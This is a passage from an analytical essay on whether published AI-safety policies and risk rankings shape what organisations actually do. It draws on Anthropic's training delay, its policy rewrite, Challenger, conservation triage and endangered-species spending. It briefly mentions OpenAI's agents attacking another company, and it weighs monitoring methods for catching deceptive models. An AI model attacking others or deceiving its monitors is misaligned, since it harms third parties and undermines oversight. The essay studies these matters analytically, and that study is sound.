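Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model until it could meet a higher standard is a clearer example of the mechanism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the extra time was mainly for improving the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Dozens of engineers had already left capabilities work for safety and related teams before the move of more than 100 employees described earlier, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These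 events fit the argument. However, Anthropic's executives chose the higher standard shortly before they applied it. The case is therefore good evidence that placing a condition on a valuable project draws staff to the work of meeting it, but it is little evidence of whether a scheme written years in advance would do the same.

The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than the argument assumes. Anthropic continued its smaller research runs. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially less than two weeks after a company's stock market debut. But if investors do reward caution, an AI developer loses less by following its rules, and its product managers have less reason to rush staff onto work on the missing safeguard.

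### Why a departure can be a success

The other argument for this view is about cases where managers don't follow the scheme. Nobody who writes a ranking can foresee every case. The roads department's engineers had no factor for a hospital opening across the river, and a scheme with a factor for every possible event would have been unusable. It is more practical to write a simple ranking that suits most bridges and let the director depart from it, as long as the director records the reason.

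Having to write down a reason that colleagues will find convincing discourages directors from departing from the ranking without a good one. These reasons also help the engineers improve the ranking. If three directors in a row mention hospitals, access to hospitals should become a factor.

Karnofsky saw this kind of pressure at Anthropic after the company published a report explaining how it met the ASL-3 standard. When employees discussed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk but still let the company make changes when it had good reasons.

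He prefers this to rigid rules, which he thinks can do harm when the people who write them guess wrong about the future. Employees who consider a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. The rule can also take up the time of the people who care most about safety, who often do the work it creates, and turn everyone else against safety measures in general. Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion from outside the company. They were unhappy about the rewrite at first, but decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

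Critics reply that an organisation can explain anything. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In the critic's view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea at the time. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

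Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. When a director overrides a ranking, the ranking remains, and an auditor can count the override against it. But a company that rewrites its rule may then comply fully with the new version. So the argument from recorded departures is much stronger for overrides than for rewrites, unless somebody also keeps comparing the company's conduct with the old version.

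### How far to trust the testimony

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic had a motive to describe its old policy as a success while removing the strictest part, and Karnofsky was defending a rewrite he had led. OpenAI had a motive to look careful after its agents attacked another company.

Even if everyone is telling the truth, Anthropic might have built the same filters without a rule. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the company has tried "to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". Leaders with those priorities might write a strict rule about biological weapons and also pay for good filters, without the rule causing the spending. Anthropic points out that some other companies have introduced similar filters. That could mean companies would have built the filters anyway, or that similar frameworks had similar effects,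 since several competitors adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic.

People who hold this view can reply that much of the testimony is unflattering. Karnofsky admits that the policy may have distorted security work and put pressure on risk assessments, and he isn't sure the filters justified all the effort. Someone who only wanted to advertise the policy would probably have left this out. They can also say that good intentions don't explain why so many departments cooperated, because each might have agreed that filters were worthwhile and still put its own deadlines first.

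This reply is reasonable, and it makes it likely that the policy affected the timing and thoroughness of the work. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic wouldn't have done the work at all without the policy. As a remedy, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

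### What the view predicts

If ranking schemes direct the work and most departures from them are reasoned, departures should be few, because the scheme handles ordinary cases and anyone who departs from it must justify it. Nearly all departures should also appear in the log as authorised overrides.

Managers should write the explanations when they make the decision, and mention facts that were unknown when the scheme was written or that it has no factor for. If managers give the same reason every year, they should eventually add it to the scheme.

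Unforeseen facts can make a model look more or less dangerous than its test score suggested, so departures should also be stricter than the rule about as often as they are more lenient. If nearly every departure allows a release that the rule would have stopped, commercial pressure is a more likely explanation than unforeseen facts. This assumes that the rule was about right to begin with, because sensible departures from an overly strict rule would mostly relax it.

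Testing this takes a fair number of cases. If departures were equally likely to favour release or caution, at least eight out of ten would favour release only about 5% of the time, but three out of three would do so 12.5% of the time. AI developers have disclosed few departures, and they have more reason to publicise the cautious ones.

If the forcing function argument is right, the team working on a safeguard should also grow as a model approaches the threshold that would hold up its release. When a company is short of people, projects that have only a deadline should lose staff before projects that a release depends on.

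## The view that other pressures decide

Other people think that competition, revenue, politics and publicity determine what an organisation does, and that it publishes a ranking mainly to reassure outsiders. On this view, an organisation's work may still often match its ranking, but mostly where following the ranking requires little sacrifice.

*Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) describes an extreme example from a Swedish city. Voters wanted many new buildings, but the city could afford only one. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians wrote a new list with the school next to last. A month later they left the school out of the budget and included four other projects. The following year, the city carried out only one of those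 four, a new town hall.

The match rate against the first list is zero, but picking one of the 44 projects at random would also miss the top one 98% of the time. The timing is stronger evidence, because the politicians demoted the school within weeks of campaigning on it.

### Rules as ceremony

The classic explanation for this kind of gap comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, written goals and policies) from its daily work. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whereas most theorists had assumed the purpose was to coordinate complicated work. A company with a safety department looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department makes anyone safer.

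This matters most where outsiders can't easily judge the results. Drivers can tell whether a car works, so a carmaker has to make cars that do. Schools, research units and government agencies depend more on matching people's idea of how a good school or agency looks. AI safety research seems to be in the same position, because nobody can count the disasters it has prevented.

But the expected rules are general and often fit the work badly. Managers who enforced them strictly would waste effort and create a public record of failures. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations respond by *decoupling*, or separating the rules they display from their daily practice. Managers keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals, make inspection a formality and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, make treating patients their goal, rather than curing them, and try to ignore information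 on cure rates. An AI developer could similarly count the safety tests it has run without checking whether they made its models safer.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations generally assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Sincere testimony from employees is therefore weak evidence against decoupling.

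Brunsson argued, more cynically, that organisations facing conflicting demands can satisfy one group with talk, another with decisions and a third with what they produce. The Swedish city gave the school's supporters a campaign promise and other groups a line in the budget, and built a town hall. Critics could describe OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and the resignations that followed, in similar terms. Each person may still be consistent, because different departments do the talking, deciding and producing.

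Brunsson also thought that advocating one course of action can make it easier to take the opposite one. He suggested that socialist governments often find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages, and that conservative governments often find it easier to carry out socialist policies. If he is right, a developer known for caution could release a risky model with less protest than one known for recklessness. The correlation between ranking and spending could then be negative, rather than weak as Meyer and Rowan's theory implies.

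### Deviation that nobody intended

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because the O-rings (rubber seals) in a booster rocket failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) reports in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule, and she concluded that the disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct". She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules under pressure to keep to a schedule, as the official investigation had led the public to believe.

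Engineers had originally expected no damage to the O-rings. When they found some after a flight, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. That decision became the precedent for the next one. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this as confirming that they understood the joint. Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. Each step looked small and reasonable, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had recommended the earlier launches.

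On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Their charts were inconsistent, and NASA expected numerical proof. Four of the contractor's managers reversed the recommendation during a private discussion. People on the call at two other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that a senior NASA manager had started listing the people he would need to call to stop the launch. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication within layers of NASA's administration.

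Vaughan accepts that money mattered. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a programme that would largely pay for itself through frequent flights, so everyone knew the schedule was important without being told. But in her account, no manager knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety.

After the Challenger disaster, NASA fixed the booster joint, replaced the managers held responsible and tightened its decision rules. Seventeen years later, it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam broke off a fuel tank and hit the wing. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, found the same pattern in both accidents. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and managers had come to see it as an acceptable risk.

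These accounts would lead an auditor to expect different things from an organisation's records.

| | Meyer and Rowan: rules as ceremony | Brunsson: talk offsets action | Vaughan: standards drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking and work | Little connection | Sometimes opposed | Close agreement with the current standard |
| Change over time | Stable rules, varying practice | Priorities that shift with the audience | Small steps, each justified by the last |
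| Paperwork | Little data on results | Promises and budgets that nobody carries out | Complete and honest |

A drifting organisation could therefore have a compliance rate of 100%. To detect the drift, an auditor would have to compare the evidence that managers accept today with what they would have accepted several years ago. The accounts also differ on disclosure. Structural secrecy leaves gaps in what outsiders learn, but gives no reason to expect them to favour the organisation. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, argues that AI developers' unannounced policy changes fit decoupling better, because developers announce weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones.

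### The race between developers

Competition could lead even a developer that cares about safety to release a model too early. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs another three months of safety work. If both release now, each earns $500 million over those months. If both wait, each earns $400 million from its older models. If only one waits, it earns $200 million and its rival earns $700 million.

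Suppose also that each company's leaders would give up $150 million to avoid the danger, and that they avoid it only if both companies wait. Adding that benefit gives the following values for one company, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company waits | 550 | 200 |
| Company releases | 700 | 500 |

Both companies would rather wait together than release together. But each does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release. If their leaders valued safety at more than $300 million, each company would wait, provided it was sure the other would too. Neither would wait alone, however highly its leaders valued safety, because in this example the rival's release causes the whole danger by itself.

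The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. Two models without good safeguards are probably more dangerous than one, because criminals can try both and thieves can target both, so a company may prevent some harm by waiting even if others don't. The assumption is also convenient for anyone who wants to release a model, which may be why Anthropic requires extra approval for decisions that rely heavily on it.

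Executives may also gain personally from a release. If an executive owns $50 million of shares and a delay would cut the price by 10%, waiting costs that person $5 million, while the benefits of waiting are spread over everyone. This part of the case is more speculative, because it depends on the details of people's contracts. A bonus for launching this quarter encourages haste, but shares that executives can't sell for four years also give them a reason to avoid a disaster during that time. People can also feel pressure to keep to a schedule without any personal financial gain, as NASA's engineers did.

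### Who decides whether an argument is strong?

A company in a race needs a policy that won't force it to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic gave itself such a policy when it rewrote its own in 2026. Anthropic had previously tied capability levels to required safeguards. Mowshowitz says those levels were meant to make the company keep its promises, even if that later proved expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't.

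The rewrite replaced those levels with the "strong argument" standard, which Anthropic promises to meet unilaterally only when it has a significant lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic judges its own arguments. He thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is strong if a release matters enough, so the standard rules out almost nothing.

Mowshowitz also points out that new models come out about every two months, more often than Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company promises to update its analysis for each new model, but it can release the model whatever the analysis concludes. He thinks the most likely situation is that Anthropic has a strong rival with weaker safeguards and no significant lead of its own. He found no clear standard for that case and presumes the company would go ahead.

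Mowshowitz expects the policy to have some influence, and he welcomes the requirement for board approval in certain cases. He also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was unlikely to carry out serious sabotage. He worries that as models become more dangerous, Anthropic will still find its own arguments convincing when he no longer does.

This is a good objection to treating the policy as a constraint. If the wording fits every decision, an analyst has no cases to put in the row for "rule required a hold" and can't calculate a compliance rate. Anthropic's decisions may still be good, but outsiders can't use the policy to tell. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

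### Two replies

Defenders of the frameworks say some ambiguity is unavoidable when the risks are new. Nobody has years of accident records for AI systems that do their own research, so a precise threshold may measure the wrong thing. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for developers that don't yet know where every limit should be, but he thinks it is a bad sign if they can't name any limits.

The Challenger case offers the defenders some support. The engineers were right, but they lost the argument partly because NASA demanded precise, numerical proof and they had mostly observations and intuition. A vaguer standard might have let their doubts stop the launch, but only if the people who wanted to launch had to prove it was safe. A "strong argument" standard could work similarly for AI if someone other than the developer decided whether the argument was strong.

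Some goals also take years to reach. *Talk-Action Dynamics* (Morsing, 2019) discusses corporate promises that take considerable effort to carry out and extend into an unknown future. Early in such a project, it is normal for a company to have done less than it promised, so an analyst who measures the gap in the first year may mistake unfinished work for hypocrisy. A deadline helps to distinguish the two, provided the company doesn't keep moving it.

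The other reply is that developers have made sacrifices to be cautious, as when OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training. A company that cared only about appearances could have published another document instead and given up far less.

This is evidence that the company did more than talk, but the pause could still be for show, because organisations do spend money on appearances. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner, who may add little to its teaching but brings it prestige. A pause is more convincing if it stops the specific work classed as dangerous under the rule, and if the company didn't advertise it. On the second point, the training delay disclosed in Anthropic's share filing is better evidence than a delay announced by its chief executive.

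### Departures, deadlines and disclosure

If commercial pressure decides, departures from a threshold rule should mostly favour release. Departures towards caution should happen mainly when delay would do little commercial harm or when the public is watching closely, such as just after an accident. If standards are drifting instead, the records will show few departures, because managers will have changed what they count as acceptable before each decision.

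Lenient departures should also cluster around commercial deadlines, such as a rival's launch or a share sale. Suppose 20% of a company's releases come within a week of a rival's launch. If six of its ten lenient departures do too, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce six or more only about 0.6% of the time. The departures must be compared with the company's other releases rather than with all days, because they can happen only when it releases a model. The test is weak when rivals launch often. If four rivals each release a model every two months on unrelated dates, about two-thirds of all days fall within a week of a launch. The company's own deadlines, such as a date promised to a large customer, would then be more useful.

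Finally, if this view is right, companies will be less likely to disclose departures that look bad. Testing this requires a source that the company doesn't control, such as court records or reports by outside evaluators with access to its files. For example, those records might show ten lenient departures and ten cautious ones, of which the company had announced three lenient and eight cautious. Poor communication between departments could explain why some of each went unannounced, but not why so many more of the lenient ones did.

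## The view that a risk rank should not set spending

Many economists and risk analysts argue that an organisation shouldn't base its spending on the size of its risks, because the size of a risk is different from the benefit of working on it. On this view, a gap between a risk ranking and a budget is not necessarily a failure, and an organisation whose spending closely matched its ranking would be making a mistake.

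### A budget of ten

A team has a budget of 10 and three possible projects, each of which tackles a different risk.

| Project | Size of risk | Cost | Share of risk removed | Risk removed | Risk removed per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 10 | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 20% | 12 | 2.4 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 25% | 10 | 2.0 |

If the team follows the risk ranking, it spends everything on A and removes 5 units of risk. It would remove 22 units by funding B and C, the projects that remove the most risk per unit of cost.

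Of the two projects in the better choice, only B ranks in the top two by risk, so the match rate is 50%. Picking two of the three projects at random would give 67% on average, so the lift is 0.75. An auditor who relied on these figures would conclude that the team had done worse than chance.

Ranking risks by size works when every project removes a similar share of its risk for the same money. Here the largest risk is only 2.5 times the smallest, but the same money removes ten times as large a share of C's risk as of A's. Project A removes 5% of its risk and would have to remove more than 22% before the team should choose it.

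None of this makes A's risk acceptable. An AI developer that can't find a good safeguard can still hold the model back, so a danger that nobody knows how to reduce may be a strong reason not to release the model even if research on it would be a poor use of the budget. The argument is therefore much stronger against using rankings to divide up a budget than against threshold rules. *Ranking Hazardous-Waste Sites for Remedial Action* (National Academies, 1994) draws a similar distinction for contaminated land between ranking sites by a numerical score and setting priorities, and notes that most analytic systems do only the ranking.

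### Noah's Ark

The best-known formula for ranking by benefit and cost comes from conservation. The economist Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with an ark too small for every species. The ark's size stands for a conservation budget, and taking a species aboard stands for paying for a project that improves its chance of survival. Weitzman wanted Noah to have a simple list to check at the door, so he derived a score for each species:

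R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, or how much it differs from its closest relatives. U is its direct value to people, who may find it useful or like it. ΔP is how much the project raises the species' probability of survival, and C is the project's cost. Noah starts with the species that has the highest R and works down until the ark is full.

For example, suppose a frog with no close relatives has a D of 8 and a U of 1. A $2 million project would raise its chance of survival by 5 percentage points, so R is (8 + 1) × 0.05 / 2, or 0.225. A sparrow has a D of 3 and a U of 2, and a $1 million project would raise its chance of survival by 30 percentage points, so R is (3 + 2) × 0.3 / 1, or 1.5. The sparrow gets funded first, although losing the frog would be worse. This would be true even if the frog were much closer to extinction, because the formula has no term for how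 endangered a species is now.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service does almost the opposite. Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah’s Ark in a Warming World*, explain that it gives each protected species a priority number based first on the degree of threat, then on its potential for recovery and finally on its distinctiveness. A species under moderate threat can't overtake one under high threat, however good its prospects, and cost plays no part in the number. (Actual spending has followed these numbers only loosely.)

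Weitzman also found that Noah should protect a favoured group of species as much as possible and the others as little as possible, rather than share the budget evenly. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) describes his example of two related species, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. Noah can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same money. Weitzman would spend it on the species with the 99% chance.

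He would do so because related species share genes. Suppose each species has 50 genes of its own, they share another 100, and each survives or dies out independently of the other. Helping either species saves 0.5 of its own genes on average. The shared genes survive if at least one species does, and the chance of that starts at 99.01%. Helping the safer species raises it to 100%, which saves another 0.99 genes on average. Helping the endangered one raises it only to 99.02%, which saves another 0.01. In total, helping the safer species saves 1.49 genes on average, compared with 0.51 for the endangered one.

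Weitzman's formula depends on strong assumptions. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, point out that it assumes each extra percentage point of survival probability costs the same. For threatened Australian birds, the cost rises as the risk of extinction approaches zero, so raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% may be far more expensive than raising it from 1% to 2%. The formula also ignores relationships between species. Protecting prey can also help its predator, and Courtois and colleagues show that such effects can reverse the ranking. Similarly, an AI safety team might give priority to a better test for deception because several other projects would benefit from it.

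### Moving money between recovery plans

Gerber (2016), in *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery*, analysed the cost-effectiveness of recovery plans for 1,125 species protected by US law. The plans called for $1.21 billion a year, but agencies received less than a quarter of that and divided it unevenly. Cosier (2016), in *U.S. needs Robin Hood approach to saving endangered species, researcher argues*, reports that a Texas cactus got 2% of what officials estimated it needed, while the Steller sea lion got more than its plan recommended.

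Gerber compared each species' funding with the amount its plan called for and checked whether its population was growing. She labelled species "costly failures" if they received more than their plans called for and still declined, and used "injurious neglect" for species that were underfunded and declining. She calculated that $17 million a year of surplus from 50 costly failures would cover the entire shortfall for 182 neglected species, while leaving the 50 with their full recommended budgets. That is an average of about $340,000 from each costly failure and $93,000 for each neglected species.

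The calculation is about money rather than survival. A fully funded plan can fail, as the costly failures did. Some of those species might have declined faster without the extra money, so taking it away could do harm. Gerber expects better results because the money would fund more plans adequately. But "I'm not arguing this is the way it should be done," she said in The Wildlife Society's *Wildlife funding could better prioritize recovery*. She wanted society to decide on the criteria.

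### Flaws in the scores

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the tables that organisations use to turn ratings for frequency and severity into a priority level. One flaw is *range compression*, where very different risks get the same rating. For example, a table might give top priority to any event with a yearly probability above 10% and a cost above $1 million. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million would then get the same rating as a 90% chance of losing $100 million, though the expected losses are $121,000 and $90 million.

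The table can also put risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of $4.5 million, but it ranks below the $121,000 risk because its probability is too low for the top rating. Cox showed that these tables can lead to worse decisions than random choice when severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones. Many risks from AI probably fit that pattern. Cox recommended using the tables with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, prefers simple numerical models that managers then review.

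Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, examined schemes that score each project separately and fund the highest scorers first. These schemes choose poorly when the projects' uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose an AI developer can afford two of three methods for catching deceptive models. Two of them read a model's written reasoning. Each has a 60% chance of working, but they work or fail together because both depend on that reasoning being reliable. The third studies the model's internal activity and has a 50% chance of working, independent of the other two. Funding the two highest scorers gives a 60% chance that at least one method works. Replacing one of them with the third raises that to 80%.

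Cox's solution is to choose the whole portfolio together. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths studied how people make such choices for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. They found that people are fairly good at comparing groceries by price per ounce, but worse at choosing interventions one by one based on risk reduction per dollar. They suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each with an estimate of its total effect.

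Many scores also ignore the budget. Cox (2012) notes in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* that commercial risk software often uses formulas that leave out cost, such as probability times impact. Even ranking projects by benefit per unit of cost can mislead when projects are large. If the team with a budget of 10 could also buy project D, which costs 6 and removes 15 units, D would have the highest benefit per unit of cost, at 2.5. But buying D would leave only 4, too little for B or C, so the team would remove 15 units instead of 22. With a budget of 11, it should buy D and B and remove 27.

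### Estimates that managers can bend

Critics of this approach argue that it gives managers more numbers to manipulate. The size of a risk is already uncertain, and benefit per cost adds two more estimates. A manager who wants to fund A could claim that it will remove 25% of the risk it addresses, and if A is new research, that claim would be hard to disprove. People may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman, 1998) called "the fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in its field. For example, an official who favours pandas can assign them a higher utility (U).

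Defenders reply that spending by risk size also relies on an unstated estimate, that projects are about equally tractable (equally able to reduce their risks for the money). They prefer written estimates, which colleagues can challenge. Partly for this reason, Gerber, Runge and colleagues worked with the Fish and Wildlife Service to build a prototype decision tool, described in *Endangered species recovery* (2018).

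Analysts can also check how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. If the team had overstated the benefits of B and C fourfold, the two would still remove 5.5 units, compared with A's 5. This check works well when the differences are large. It doesn't help much in choosing between B and C, whose scores are so close that a small exaggeration could reverse their order.

### Familiar work and hopeless cases

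Tractability is also easier to estimate for familiar work. A team that has built ten filters can predict how well the eleventh will work, while a team with a new idea for making models honest can only guess. Cautious managers may therefore fund another filter. Specialists who rate AI research topics by tractability as well as importance could also be biased toward familiar work.

Conservationists have been wrong about which cases were hopeless. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, recount that Norman Myers suggested abandoning the Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon, to help birds with better prospects. Only four remained in the wild in 1974. By the late 1990s there were 350 to 500, although the number later fell below 250. Work on difficult cases can also produce methods that help other species. In Discover's *Should Conservationists Allow Some Species to Die Out*, the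 ecologist Stuart Pimm describes the condor and whooping crane programmes as valuable testing grounds.

But a calculation of benefits can include what a team learns. Suppose A has a 10% chance of removing half the risk and a 90% chance of removing nothing, which averages to 5%, and a pilot study costing 1 would reveal whether A works. If the team can add that 1 to its budget of 10, it can run the pilot, then buy A if the result is good and B and C if it is not. It will remove 50 units 10% of the time and 22 units 90% of the time, for an average of 24.8. That is 2.8 units more than buying B and C without the pilot, for an extra cost of 1, which makes the pilot better value than B. The objection is stronger for research that nobody can test cheaply.

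### Does triage abandon the worst cases?

In emergency medicine, triage means directing scarce care to the patients it can help most. Some conservationists think it is wrong to treat species this way. Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* that very few species are beyond recovery and that budgets can grow. They cite an estimate that conserving species adequately would cost $76.1 billion a year, less than 0.1% of the world economy. Buckley (2016) says in *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation* that if conservationists accept some extinctions, their opponents will find it easier to argue for others, and future budgets will shrink.

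Smith and colleagues provide the best evidence that small populations can recover. They studied 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild individuals since 1950. Of the 51 that received direct help, such as predator control or captive breeding, 31 recovered to at least 100. Only two of the other 90 did. Conservationists may have chosen to help species with better prospects, so the help probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

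These results count against writing off a species because it is rare, but they don't refute Weitzman's formula. If tiny populations respond well to help, their ΔP is high and they should move up the list. *Prioritisation to prevent extinction* similarly argues that triage should mean comparing the expected results of investments, not drawing up a list of species to abandon. Any limited budget also leaves some cases underfunded. More than 100 of the plans in Gerber's study received less than a tenth of their proposed funding.

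Buckley's political objection is harder to answer, because it concerns the size of future budgets. An AI developer that publicly gave up on reducing a grave risk might make it easier for its competitors to do the same. It could partly avoid this by asking for more money while spending its current budget on the most effective projects. Whatever its future budget, a safety team with ten engineers this quarter still has to decide what they should work on.

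### Where the three views disagree

| | Rankings direct the work | Other pressures decide | Risk rank should not set spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does rank predict action? | Yes, apart from a few recorded departures | Mainly when following it requires little sacrifice | Only weakly if managers choose well, because benefit per cost should predict better |
| Do overrides improve outcomes? | Usually, because managers know things the scheme's authors didn't | Rarely, because most protect revenue or reputation | Yes, when they move money to work that removes more risk for its cost |
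| Do binding rules or outside checks narrow the gap? | Yes, by giving more people a reason to do the work | Only if outsiders can see the evidence and enforce the rule | Perhaps, but forcing spending to follow risk size would do harm |

A low match rate alone doesn't show whether commercial pressure or good judgement caused the departures from the ranking. An analyst also has to look at which projects moved up. If they were cheap and effective, managers were probably choosing projects by their benefit. If they mostly helped with a product launch or responded to bad publicity, commercial pressure is the better explanation.

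To judge a manager's decision to override a risk ranking, analysts need to estimate what would have happened if the manager had followed it. For rules and outside checks, the most useful comparisons are between similar organisations with and without them, or between one organisation before and after a change. Analysts should measure how much risk the spending removes as well as how often it matches the ranking.

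## Evidence from public agencies

The United States' endangered species programme is the best test of whether a ranking predicts spending. The Fish and Wildlife Service gives protected species priority numbers and must report to Congress every year what federal agencies, and states with federal grants, spent on each species. Researchers have compared the priority numbers with spending from as far back as 1989.

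### How the Service ranks species

Congress told the Service in 1979 to set up a priority system, and the Service settled on the main rules in 1983. The priority numbers run from 1 (highest) to 18, with one for each combination of threat (high, moderate or low), recovery potential (high or low) and distinctiveness (the only member of its genus, an ordinary species or a subspecies). Threat matters most, then recovery potential, then distinctiveness.

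A species also gets a "c" if protecting it conflicts with construction or other economic activity. The "c" only breaks ties, so a 3c goes ahead of a plain 3 but behind a 2. The Service told its staff to treat the numbers as a guide, not an inflexible framework for dividing up money.

### The first comparisons

Simon, Leff and Doerksen (1995), in *Allocating scarce resources for endangered species recovery*, compared species' priority ranks with the US Fish and Wildlife Service's own spending in fiscal year 1990. They were policy analysts at the Interior Department, which runs the Service. They found no relationship between a species' rank and its funding. Two factors used in the ranking, recovery potential and conflict with development, did correlate with funding. Mammals, birds and fish were also more likely than other species to receive any funding.

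In a 1994 working paper, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, the economists Metrick and Weitzman reported a stranger result, that agencies spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on animals at higher risk. In the published version, *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), they separated "scientific" traits, such as endangerment, from "visceral" ones, such as body size, and found that the visceral traits mattered much more overall. In 1998, they compared American practice with a ranking by benefit and cost. The 1996 and 1998 papers covered only vertebrates.

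This result doesn't quite show whether spending followed the Service's own ranking, though, because Metrick and Weitzman took their measure of endangerment from The Nature Conservancy, a private conservation group. They named the grizzly bear as an animal with high charisma and relatively low endangerment, but in 2003 the Service ranked it 3c, which means a high threat. Someone who followed the Service's list would still have spent a lot on grizzly bears.

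*Avian Conservation under the Endangered Species Act* (Restani and Marzluff, 2001) used the Service's own numbers to compare the ranks of 85 bird species with state and federal spending on them from 1992 to 1995, and found that spending correlated with rank. *Conservation Under the Endangered Species Act* (Restani and Marzluff, 2002) extended the comparison to 179 land vertebrates. Rank again correlated with spending but explained less than 4% of its variation (a correlation below 0.2). The degree of threat, which is supposed to matter most, had no effect on spending. Species with good recovery prospects, wide ranges or a conflict with development received more money than their ranks called for, and island species received less.

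### Borck's coefficients

Borck reran the earlier models with more species and more years, 1989 to 1997. His model of the priority system covers 260 vertebrates and predicts the natural logarithm of average yearly spending. A one-unit rise in a factor with coefficient b therefore multiplies spending by e to the power b.

| Difference between two otherwise similar species | Coefficient | Difference in spending |
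| --- | --- | --- |
| One place lower in the priority ranking | −0.055 | 5% less |
| Conflict with development | 1.412 | 4.1 times as much |
| Twice the body length | 0.617 on the log of length | 53% more |
| One step safer on the Conservancy's five-point scale | 0.852 | 2.3 times as much |
| Reptile instead of fish | −1.541 | 79% less |

The coefficient on rank has the expected sign, and chance would produce one this large only about 3% of the time. But conflict, the tie-breaker, has far more weight than rank. On these figures, a species ranked eighteenth with a conflict would get about 60% more than a species ranked first without one.

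When Borck split the rank into its parts, only recovery potential clearly mattered. Species with low potential got about half as much money as those with high potential. When he added two political factors, he found that species for which Congress had earmarked money got about twice as much as others, and so did species living in a state with a senator on the subcommittee that controls the Interior Department's budget.

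He warns against reading the coefficients as causal effects, and the coefficient for conflict illustrates the problem. Federal agencies must ensure that their projects don't jeopardise a protected species, so an agency that runs a dam may spend heavily on the fish that the dam threatens, whatever their rank. That spending would have more to do with legal duty than with favouritism.

The odd result for endangerment may also come from how species get onto the list. Borck suggests that people notice when a well-known animal declines, so it gets protection while it is still fairly numerous, whereas an obscure fish may have to be nearly extinct first. The protected animals that attract the most money would then tend to be the less endangered ones, even if nobody deliberately favoured less endangered animals.

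### The auditors' kinder verdict

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Endangered Species* (2005) that the Service's recovery spending was generally consistent with its priorities. Of the $127 million that the Service spent on individual species from 2000 to 2003, about 95% went to species ranked 1 to 9 (possibly nearer 94%, because the auditors rounded the figures that make up this total).

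That figure is high mainly because ranks 1 to 9 held 92% of the species. Dividing the money equally among all the species would have produced almost the same result. The lift, which is the share of money divided by the share of species, is only 1.03, and it couldn't have gone above 1.09 even if the lower ranks had received nothing. The figures for the top group alone are more informative.

| Ranks | Species in 2003 | Share of species | Share of money | Lift |
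| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
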